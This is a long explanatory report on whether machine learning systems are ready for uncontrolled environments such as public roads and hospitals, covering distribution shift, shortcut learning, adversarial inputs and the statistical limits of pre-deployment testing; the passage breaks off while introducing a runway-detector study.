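# Deploying Machine Learning Systems in Uncontrolled Environments: Readiness, Monitoring and Updating

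## Controlled and uncontrolled environments, and the argument in outline

Machine learning builds software by training a program on examples instead of having a programmer write its rules. Manufacturers, hospitals and technology companies use such software to steer cars, read medical scans, guide robots and carry out tasks on the internet. It works well on inputs that resemble its training examples and less dependably on others. A factory owner can keep out most unfamiliar inputs, but nobody can do that on a public road. Engineers, regulators and companies disagree about whether today's systems are ready for such places.

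The main reference work on the question is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the study committee, which worked with funding from Open Philanthropy. The report covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, hospital robots and the power grid, but not chatbots or other pure software. It describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

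### Basic terms

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. In a driverless car, the software that finds pedestrians in camera images is usually a learned component, but the brakes are not. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the component until its errors on the training examples are small. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so the examples serve as the specification.

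*Harm* means injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a *hazard* is anything that could lead to it. *Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. In the simplest version the two are multiplied:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

This puts a nuclear meltdown (very rare, catastrophic) and a car crash (common, usually moderate) on one scale. A system counts as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting, and the tolerable level changes over time. The National Academies committee points out that the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline could impose on its passengers today.

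The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. ISO (2023), the international standards body, uses the term for automated driving, where an ODD might specify certain streets, daylight and dry weather. Other systems can have one too. The ODD of a system that reads medical scans could name the scanner models, the body part and the kinds of patient. BSI (2023), the British standards body, has a separate term for the real conditions where a vehicle will run, because these may include some that the ODD leaves out.

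An *open world* is a setting that produces kinds of objects or events absent from the training data. These can appear even inside the system's operational design domain (ODD). For example, a dry street at noon may satisfy every condition in a self-driving car's ODD, yet someone can still ride down it on a type of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers collected their images. An *uncontrolled environment* is a setting in which nobody limits what the system may encounter. It is fully uncontrolled when there is also no human ready to intervene.

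### Four deployments, from controlled to uncontrolled

A welding robot behind a fence works in a largely controlled environment, because the fence keeps people out and the factory decides which parts arrive. The Docklands Light Railway in London, which has run automatically for years, is a similar case. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, attribute the good safety record of such systems to their well-defined and partly controlled settings, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. They class robots that share a workspace with people as harder cases, along with cars on public roads.

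A program that reads scans in one hospital has less protection. Staff choose the scanner and a doctor can check the result, but nobody chooses the patients. Problems often start when a second hospital adopts the same program. The National Academies committee describes imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used among military veterans or rural patients. Even if every new patient resembles some case in the training data, the error rate rises because cases that were rare in training, on which the program is weakest, become more common. Keeping the program in one hospital keeps the mix of patients steadier, though a new disease could still appear.

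A company running a driverless car in a mapped city chooses the streets and can suspend service in bad weather, but the public determines everything else the car encounters. The car has no driver to take over, although remote staff may be able to answer queries it sends.

The least controlled case is a software agent on the open internet, meaning an AI program that reads web pages, runs commands and acts on a user's behalf. Its makers do not choose the pages it reads, and some people write pages to mislead it. These agents run on foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and adapted to many tasks. According to the National Academies, developers of such models define the range of environments only implicitly, through whatever the training data cover, which makes the range hard to characterise for safety purposes. If nobody reviews the agent's actions before they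 take effect, its environment is fully uncontrolled.

This scale ranks environments by control, which is different from risk. A fenced robot can kill a technician who climbs in, while an agent that books the wrong restaurant does little damage.

### Restricting the domain or covering every domain

Safety engineers for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants first fix the domain, meaning where and how the system will operate. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, choose safeguards, and write these up as requirements. After building the system, they verify that it meets the requirements and validate that the requirements suited the purpose. Once it is in service, they maintain it, watch for degradation and document changes. The evidence goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The method has an excellent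 record in aviation. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one jet flight every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that this method rests on three assumptions: a responsible human can take over, the system behaves deterministically and so is suited to testing, and the operating context is well defined. The first assumption already fails for automatic emergency braking, which must act faster than any driver could. The other two are harder to satisfy when a system has learned components and operates in an open setting.

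If engineers cannot show that a system is safe in its domain, they restrict its operating conditions further, as University of York guidance on automated vehicles recommends. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports Pappas's contrast between safety engineers, who restrict the domain until performance is good enough, and machine learning researchers, who want one model that generalises across all environments. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, adds that researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

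The committee compares the 97 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because ImageNet errors are counted per image, while the safety baseline applies to failures of a whole function, and a car that misreads one video frame gets another a fraction of a second later. The committee allows for this, since it wants engineers to design systems that meet the baseline even though no learned component can meet it alone, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a laser-based range sensor) to the cameras.

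For that work, the National Academies committee calls for "a new engineering discipline" that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety methods should be extended rather than replaced. The two positions differ little in practice, since both keep hazard analysis and safety cases and add methods for handling data, uncertainty and operation outside the intended domain.

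### The argument in steps

The case that today's systems are not ready to run without limits goes as follows.

1. **Performance guarantees hold only for data like the training data.** Learning theory can show that a model's error on a large sample predicts its error on future inputs, provided that both come from the same unchanging probability distribution. If the future inputs come from another distribution, the guarantee lapses.
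2. **Open settings produce other data.** New objects appear, and the mix of familiar ones changes.
3. **Detecting such data is imperfect.** A car restricted to clear weather may use a camera and a learned component to check for fog, and that component's mistakes then become mistakes about whether the car is inside its ODD. Detectors for new kinds of object have a related weakness. They can miss an object that differs from the known ones in a respect that never varied in training.
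4. **Testing cannot rule out rare, severe failures.** Engineers can test a detector on unfamiliar examples that they have collected. They cannot check before release that those examples resemble the surprises still to come.
5. **So, for now, a system needs a limited domain, monitoring, a fallback and an update loop.** The fallback is a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, or a human who takes over. The *update loop* is the cycle of finding a failure in use, collecting data on it, retraining, retesting and releasing.

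The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, is more pessimistic. It expects the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work to continue to sharply limit the technology's productive impact.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from missing guarantees to likely failures. A model may perform well on unfamiliar inputs even if no theorem guarantees it, and training on broader data leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar. The National Academies committee replies that no amount of variety guarantees that the training data contain every kind of variation that matters. That is true, but it doesn't establish how often the gaps cause harm, which requires evidence from use. The conclusion also depends on how much risk is acceptable, because nobody can rule out rare, severe failures by human drivers or doctors either.

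### The case against waiting

Critics of this caution compare machines with human drivers. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, calls human driving a mass-casualty system that Americans have come to regard as normal. Distracted driving accounted for 3,208 of the 39,254 deaths on US roads in 2024. Defant writes that the human driver "is the control group" and that a machine should have to beat that driver, not an imaginary perfect one. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that the public applies a harsher test partly because nearly every driver believes they are above average.

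Waymo's driverless taxis appear to be safer than people at driving on public roads. By March 2026 they had covered more than 220 million miles, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same roads. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos save lives. So why are some people still skeptical?* (2026) notes that the data cover only mapped city streets and that the counts of serious crashes are small.

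People fail in unfamiliar situations too. Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, swerved at 19 to avoid a car merging into her lane, overcorrected, spun and hit a truck. A machine's designers can at least choose its response in advance. In December 2025 a substation fire knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Requests came in faster than staff could clear them, and cars stood still at dark intersections with their hazard lights on. Slotkin counts the night as a success because the cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash or an injury. But the human fallback failed because it could not handle hundreds of dead signals at once.

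Delaying release can also lead to avoidable deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and David Groves that compares release dates across 500 possible futures. In one comparison, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000 lives by the same year. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined, partly because cars in the model improve faster when they drive more.

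The model predates any large driverless service. It assumes that the cars are 10 percent safer on the day of release, which is the hardest fact to establish, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that no accepted method existed for measuring it. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and concluded that the right moment for release probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

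### What "ready" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from three different uses of one word.

Defant and the RAND model use the sense *better than people on average*, which compares the total harm caused by machines with the total harm caused by people. Regulators have chosen a stricter standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The draft used the phrase "competent and careful" driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Such a driver is sober and attentive, so the standard is higher than the average of everyone on the road. The rules also require manufacturers to show that the system poses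 no unreasonable risk and to monitor its performance after release.

Safety engineers ask for something closer to *within a risk limit in every scenario*, and a good average does not guarantee it. Suppose that human drivers crash once per million miles in all conditions, while a machine crashes 0.4 times per million miles in ordinary conditions and 10 times per million in a rare condition that makes up 1 percent of its driving. The machine's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.5, which is half the human rate, but in the rare condition it crashes ten times as often as a person. For this reason, the National Academies committee wants developers to set and verify performance scenario by scenario, and it judges that current learned components fall short of that standard.

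*Safe with no limits at all* is the most demanding sense. For cars it corresponds to level 5, the top of the industry's scale of driving automation, where the ODD is "unlimited" in ISO's wording. Waymo's record supports readiness in the average sense on the streets where its cars run, but it can't show readiness in the unlimited sense, because the cars don't drive everywhere. If a software agent's developer states no ODD and lets it visit any page and accept any task, the agent falls under the unlimited sense by default, and there is no narrower claim about its safety to test.

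## Why learned components fail on unfamiliar inputs

### What training guarantees

A learned component takes an input x, such as a camera image, and returns an answer f(x), such as "pedestrian". To train it, engineers collect n examples, each with an input and its correct answer y, and decide how much each mistake costs. In the simplest scheme a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the component to make the average cost over the examples as small as possible:

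average error = (1/n) × [cost(f(x₁), y₁) + … + cost(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Low error on old examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Engineers check this by holding some examples back during training and measuring the error on them afterwards. If the held-back examples and all future inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution P, then by Hoeffding's inequality the error measured on n held-back examples is within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the long-run error at least 95 percent of the time. For 10,000 examples, that is about 1.4 percentage points.

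The inequality limits the error only for the distribution that the sample came from. If the inputs in use come from another distribution Q, it gives no limit on the error under Q, just as the margin of error in a poll of Norwegians doesn't apply to Danes.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians classify it using parts of the distribution. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is the right one, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer for input x.

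- In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A car trained on summer images drives in winter. A pedestrian in a snow-covered coat is still a pedestrian, but such images now arrive more often.
- In *label shift*, P(y) changes, while the inputs that belong to each answer look as they did before. A disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.
- In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. A government changes the rule for passing a stopped school bus, and from that day the right response to an identical scene is different.

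Label shift can cause errors even when a component detects every feature correctly. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 90 percent of scans from people with a disease and on 10 percent of scans from people without it. In a clinic where 1 percent of patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has an 8 percent chance of being ill. In a specialist ward where 20 percent have it, the chance is 69 percent. A component trained on the clinic's patients will underestimate the risk of disease in ward patients with the shadow.

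In an open world, a deployed system encounters kinds of objects that were absent from its training data. This is an extreme case of label shift, because the frequency of these classes rises from zero. A component that must choose among the classes it was trained on will always misclassify such objects.

Deployments often mix these kinds of shift. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) evaluated a driving model, trained only on data from Boston, in three districts of Singapore. The average distance between the planned path and the recorded one rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore, and the collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.01 percent to between 0.10 and 0.51 percent. Singapore's streets look different, which is covariate shift. Its traffic also keeps left, so a similar-looking junction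 calls for a different path, which is concept shift. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Why rare cases suffer

Simple numbers show how much worse a scan-reading model can get when it moves to a hospital with a different mix of patients. Suppose that its error is 1 percent on common cases and 30 percent on rare ones. If rare cases make up 1 percent of inputs, the overall error is

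0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%

If the model moves to a place where rare cases make up 20 percent of inputs, the overall error is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%

The arithmetic also explains why training leaves the error on rare cases at 30 percent. Cutting the error on common cases from 1 percent to 0.9 percent lowers the original average by about 0.1 percentage points. Training would have to cut the error on rare cases from 30 percent to about 20 percent to lower the average by the same amount. When a model can't do both, minimising the average error favours the common cases.

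Engineers who know the new mix in advance can correct for it by giving each case a weight of Q(x)/P(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the original data. Here a rare case gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20 and a common case a weight of about 0.81. The weighted error on the original test set is 6.8 percent, so the engineers can predict the decline before the move. They can also use the weights in training to penalize mistakes on rare cases more heavily. The method assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, and it can't help with inputs that never appeared in the original data, because there are no examples to weight.

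### Gaps, simulators and shortcuts

The National Academies committee names gaps in coverage as one cause of distribution shift. In its example, a system trained on photographs of stop signs taken in good conditions would have trouble with those taken in harsh conditions.

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) uses recordings of real driving to measure how much worse models drive in a city missing from their training data. Researchers trained three driving models on 85,109 scenes from several cities, then trained them again with the same recipe on the 77,269 scenes left after removing Pittsburgh. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, two of the models scored about 11 points lower on Pittsburgh scenes, on a 100-point driving score. On a set of harder scenes, under a revised score, the loss was 16 to 19 points. Scores in the other cities changed by less than one point, so the smaller amount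 of data can't explain the drop. The third model, which uses no cameras or other outside sensors, lost only 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. This suggests that most of the loss came from how the other two handled unfamiliar sensor data. A notable limit of the test is that the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the model does.

Developers often fill gaps in their training data with simulated data, especially for events that are too rare or dangerous to record. This is a second cause of shift, because a simulator never matches reality exactly and a model may learn to depend on features that exist only in the simulator. Labeling mistakes in the training images cause further errors. Some errors have nothing to do with training. For example, a distant object in fog may be ambiguous to any observer.

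*Shortcut learning* happens when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not reliably connected to it elsewhere. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Minimising average error does not prevent this, because if most bear photographs contain snow, then snow predicts "bear" about as well as the animal's shape does and may be easier to learn. Held-back photographs from the same collection have the same pattern, so the test score is also good, and the error appears when the system is given a photograph of a dog in snow.

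*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models for shortcuts on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as a new type of obstacle. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8 percent lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. A rule-based program adapted to the new scenes completed 95 percent of the unfamiliar routes, so they were solvable.

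The clearest shortcuts appeared at roadworks. One model's score fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they left the sign but removed the traffic cones. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its failure. It had learned to change lanes when there were cones, because cones and blocked lanes nearly always appeared together in its training data.

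The models coped much better with unfamiliar appearances than with situations that required an unfamiliar response. With altered stop signs, unfamiliar vehicles ahead or animals in place of pedestrians, the scores of the four strongest models fell by 7.2 percent on average. They fell by 53.6 percent when the right response was unfamiliar, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. When the researchers put a large wall across the road, in most cases printed with a photograph of a road, the scores of all four models, including one with lidar, fell from about 100 to 0. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and argue that robustness there is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

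### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can search for inputs on which a model fails. An *adversarial input* is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to produce a wrong answer. Such changes almost never occur by chance, so they barely affect the average error, but an attacker can make them occur every time. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures resistance to these attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. An ordinarily trained model scores 94.78 percent on the original images and 0 percent on the attacked ones. The top entry in April 2026 scored 93.68 and 73.71 percent respectively. The main defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training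 data and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 models defended against this attack with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and found the defended models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, on average.

### Cummings's argument about top-down reasoning

More data might close the gaps one by one, but Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that it can't remove their cause. She starts from a distinction in cognitive science between *bottom-up reasoning*, in which a person builds a picture of the world from the senses, and *top-down reasoning*, in which the person uses expectations from experience to fill in what the senses miss. A driver on a snowy road sees fragments of a lane marking (bottom-up) and infers where the rest of it runs (top-down).

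Cummings places driving tasks on a scale of rising uncertainty. Staying between clear lane lines is a *skill*, and stopping at a stop sign means applying a *rule*. Recognising a stop sign behind a branch takes *knowledge*, and working out what to do when several signs contradict each other takes *expertise*. Tasks higher on the scale need more top-down reasoning. In her account, machine learning does well at skills when the sensors work, because skills depend mostly on patterns in the data, but it "fundamentally lacks" the reasoning that the upper levels need. Collecting more examples never fully fixes the problem, because every new sensor and every new condition needs its own data.

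One of her cases is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a truck. The truck was slowly backing up, and its driver expected the shuttle behind it to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle stayed where it was. However, it could not drive in reverse, so the case shows a gap in its design at least as clearly as a gap in its reasoning.

The argument can mean that machine learning can't reason top-down, or that it doesn't do so reliably enough for safety-critical work. The evidence from 2026 counts against the first claim and supports the second.

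Partly hidden stop signs, one of Cummings's examples, are no longer a general problem for driving models. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered parts of simulated stop signs with snow or stickers, three of the four strongest models were unaffected. The fourth still recognised the signs but sometimes stopped too far from the line.

Large language models provide a broader test, because they can answer questions about cause and effect, everyday physics and hypothetical situations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong, so the results are a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly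 on a single try, and given several tries, they could solve at least one question in every group. But their average score fell to about 86 percent when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try. The models therefore had the ability each task needed but did not apply it consistently.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between people and models in *An Exam for Active Observers*, which uses tasks closer to what Cummings describes. Its 85 questions require looking at an image repeatedly and checking a guess against it, for example by following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best model available for the test in July 2026 scored 10.6 percent, and agents that could write their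 own image-processing code scored between 24.7 and 50.6 percent. Both exams use still images and general-purpose models, so they don't measure how well a purpose-built driving system perceives a road.

Expectations can also make perception worse. In *Fail2Drive*, SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, often described a nonexistent car or cyclist when a group of pedestrians was walking in its lane. It hit the pedestrians in 87 percent of these scenes. The model filled in the scene with what was usual in its training data, a kind of top-down processing, and the sensor data did not correct the result.

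Cummings has not softened this position and, in slides for a later talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, recommends never using generative AI in safety-critical systems. The exam results support only a narrower rule, that an inconsistent component should not make a critical decision alone, since a designer might still use one behind an independent check.

### How far broader training data has helped

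Robotics provides some of the clearest evidence on whether broad training helps with unfamiliar inputs. Developers now train "generalist" models on data from many tasks and then adapt them to a particular job. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four models on real robots that cleaned dishes, put a sponge in a pot, unzipped a bag and folded shorts. The generalist model π0 succeeded in about 72 percent of familiar trials. Its success rate fell by roughly 5 percent when the objects were moved and by 13 percent when they were replaced with new ones. ACT, which learns each task from scratch, fell from 48 percent in familiar trials to 5 percent on new objects. But the other two generalist models succeeded in only about 13 percent of familiar trials, so broad training helps only if the adaptation to the job also works.

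Results have continued to improve. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9 percent on six real-robot tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 points higher than π0.5, a successor to π0.

The gains vary with the kind of change. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier benchmarks as showing that generalist models usually tolerate new lighting and backgrounds better than new camera angles and starting positions. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) gives an extreme example from simulation. Two versions of a generalist model did well on familiar layouts but failed every trial on all five tasks when researchers swapped the starting positions of two objects. Most likely, the models had learned the shortcut of reaching for a location instead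 of a particular object. *Fail2Drive* shows a similar pattern in driving, where models handled new appearances far better than new layouts or situations that called for a new action.

Broad data has therefore reduced the problem most where inputs look different but the right action stays the same. It helps less with shortcuts, because a larger dataset can contain the same coincidence many more times. Developers have to break the coincidence on purpose, for instance by collecting scenes where the lane is blocked but there are no cones. The results of Kelly and colleagues also show that broad data does not make a model consistent.

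A dataset collected before release cannot cover vehicles or traffic rules that don't exist yet. A system can cope with these only if it can detect that an input is unfamiliar, or if its developers notice the drift after release and retrain it.

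## What testing before deployment can establish

Most of what a system encounters after release resembles situations that engineers can produce beforehand, and they can measure how often it fails in those situations. Some inputs will still be unfamiliar, however long engineers test the system. Failure rates are also hard to measure for safety-critical systems, which should fail so rarely that even a long test may show no failures.

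### The limit from a test without failures

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or an hour of flight. If the trials are independent, the probability of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long run without failures unlikely, so a tester who sees such a run can rule out every value of p that would have made it less than 5 percent likely. The largest value left satisfies

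(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The limit holds only if the test conditions match the conditions of use, the system stays the same throughout, and the testers notice every failure.

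### Miles and hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how many miles of test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

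A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of driving the required 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer would have about a 75 percent chance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car whose true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference at 95 percent confidence. A car only 5 percent safer would need 215 billion. These figures use the average for all American roads and vehicles. A service confined to certain streets should be compared with people driving on those streets, and the lower their death rate is, the more miles the comparison takes.

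When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven more than 220 million, but it did so while running a service on public roads rather than in testing before release.

Safety engineers often set limits per hour instead of per mile. Dietterich's *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving truck on a freeway with an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 300 million hours without a death, or 34,000 years of driving for one truck. At 60 miles per hour, that is 18 billion miles, about 65 times the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, because the limit is about 65 times stricter.

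### The general result for software

Conventional software has the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA argued that testing such software long enough to measure its reliability is infeasible. They considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

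Software doesn't wear out, so a program has the same faults on its last day as on its first. It fails when an input from its environment triggers one of them. A measured failure rate therefore holds only for the environment in which engineers measured it.

Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the test. One is to run it faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a program handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the full test would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. This helps much less with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs every second, or with a car's cameras, which deliver many images per second.

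Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough either. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08 percent after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

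A designer might instead combine two components that are easier to test. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. Testers can check each rate with about 30,000 hours of driving, and if the two systems fail independently, both miss the obstacle only once in 100 million hours. But if 1 percent of the camera's misses coincide with a lidar miss, perhaps because heavy spray blinds both, the joint rate is 100 times higher. Confirming the lower joint rate directly would again take hundreds of millions of hours. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to software written in several separate versions, because experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

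Testing can still establish useful limits on how often a system fails. If 100 machines run continuously for about four months without a failure, that supports a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. This may be enough for a warehouse robot whose failures only damage boxes. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest", and they are modest compared with a standard of one failure in a billion hours.

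### What an update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but developers regularly retrain learned components. Strictly speaking, the miles that an old version drove are evidence about that version only, so the count restarts with each release. If a developer with Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars releases a new version every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. With no crashes, that would be just enough to show that the version crashes no more often than people do, but it would establish almost nothing about how often it causes deaths.

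Earlier test results are also harder to reuse after retraining than after an ordinary code repair. A programmer who changes one line of code can often list the situations in which that line runs. Retraining can change parameters throughout the model, so its response to any input may change, even one that the old version handled correctly.

Developers can make up for some of the missing test miles, but each method relies on an assumption. One method is to count less severe events, which happen more often. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car could show that it matches these rates by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. To estimate deaths from such data, the developer must assume that the machine's ratio of minor to fatal crashes is similar to that of people, who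 have about 174 reported crashes for each death. A machine might have fewer minor crashes than a person but still, very rarely, drive into a stationary truck at full speed. The human figures are also uncertain because people don't report many minor crashes. Including these, the human rate may be 382 crashes per 100 million miles.

Another approach is to use prior knowledge. Suppose the old version drove 200 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 20 million. Using only the new miles, the upper limit is 15 deaths per 100 million miles. If the developer counts each old mile as half a new one, the effective total is 120 million miles and the limit falls to 2.5. The calculation is legitimate, but the weight of one half is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and the test results do not determine it. A sceptical regulator could choose a weight of 0.05.

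The developer can also argue that the change was small. Whenever the new version fails, either the old version would have failed too or the two versions behaved differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the versions behave differently

Engineers can estimate the last term by replaying recorded drives through both versions, a form of regression testing. If the versions never differ in a way that matters over n recorded miles, the 3/n rule applies to the rate of such differences too. This is the strongest of the replies because it rests on a measurement. It works best for narrow changes. After a full retraining, the versions usually differ often, and engineers need a simulator to see what follows from a difference, because the other cars in a recording don't react to the new version's choices.

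### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can run many trials at once and lets engineers choose which ones to run. If they choose mainly dangerous situations, they find many failures, but the share of runs that fail no longer equals the failure rate in normal use. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a tool that takes a recorded traffic scene and alters the paths of other vehicles until the self-driving system does badly. The altered paths raised the number of collisions by 376 percent. Retraining on the altered scenes reduced collisions to 17.7 percent of cases. Neither number is a crash rate for normal driving, because real drivers aren't trying to cause collisions.

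*Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of situations. It has four steps.

1. Engineers write down a probability distribution P for normal operation. It covers how a trip starts, how the system behaves and what other people do.
2. They choose another distribution Q that produces dangerous situations much more often.
3. They draw n situations s₁, …, sₙ from Q, run each one in the simulator and record f(s) = 1 for a failure and f(s) = 0 otherwise.
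4. They give each result the weight P(s)/Q(s) and take the average:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × [f(s₁) × P(s₁)/Q(s₁) + … + f(sₙ) × P(sₙ)/Q(sₙ)]

(In the earlier calculation for distribution shift, Q stood for the data in use, so the weight was Q/P. Here P describes use.)

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 in 10,000 normal trips. Engineers choose the sampling distribution Q so that cut-ins happen on half of the simulated trips. Each simulated trip with a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a crash, all of them after a cut-in, the estimate is (1/1,000) × 50 × 0.0002, or 1 crash in 100,000 trips. If the engineers simulated normal trips instead, they would need about 100,000 of them to see a single crash.

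Importance sampling measures a danger well once engineers know where to look for it, but the example also shows that it gives little protection against dangers elsewhere. The other 500 simulated trips had no cut-in and no crash, though by the 3/n rule they rule out only crash rates above 0.6 percent for such trips. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 therefore assumes that ordinary trips are almost free of crashes.

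### The runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used this idea to test a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The network came from Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft and also funded the work. They generated the images in a flight simulator and counted a failure when the network did not detect the runway.

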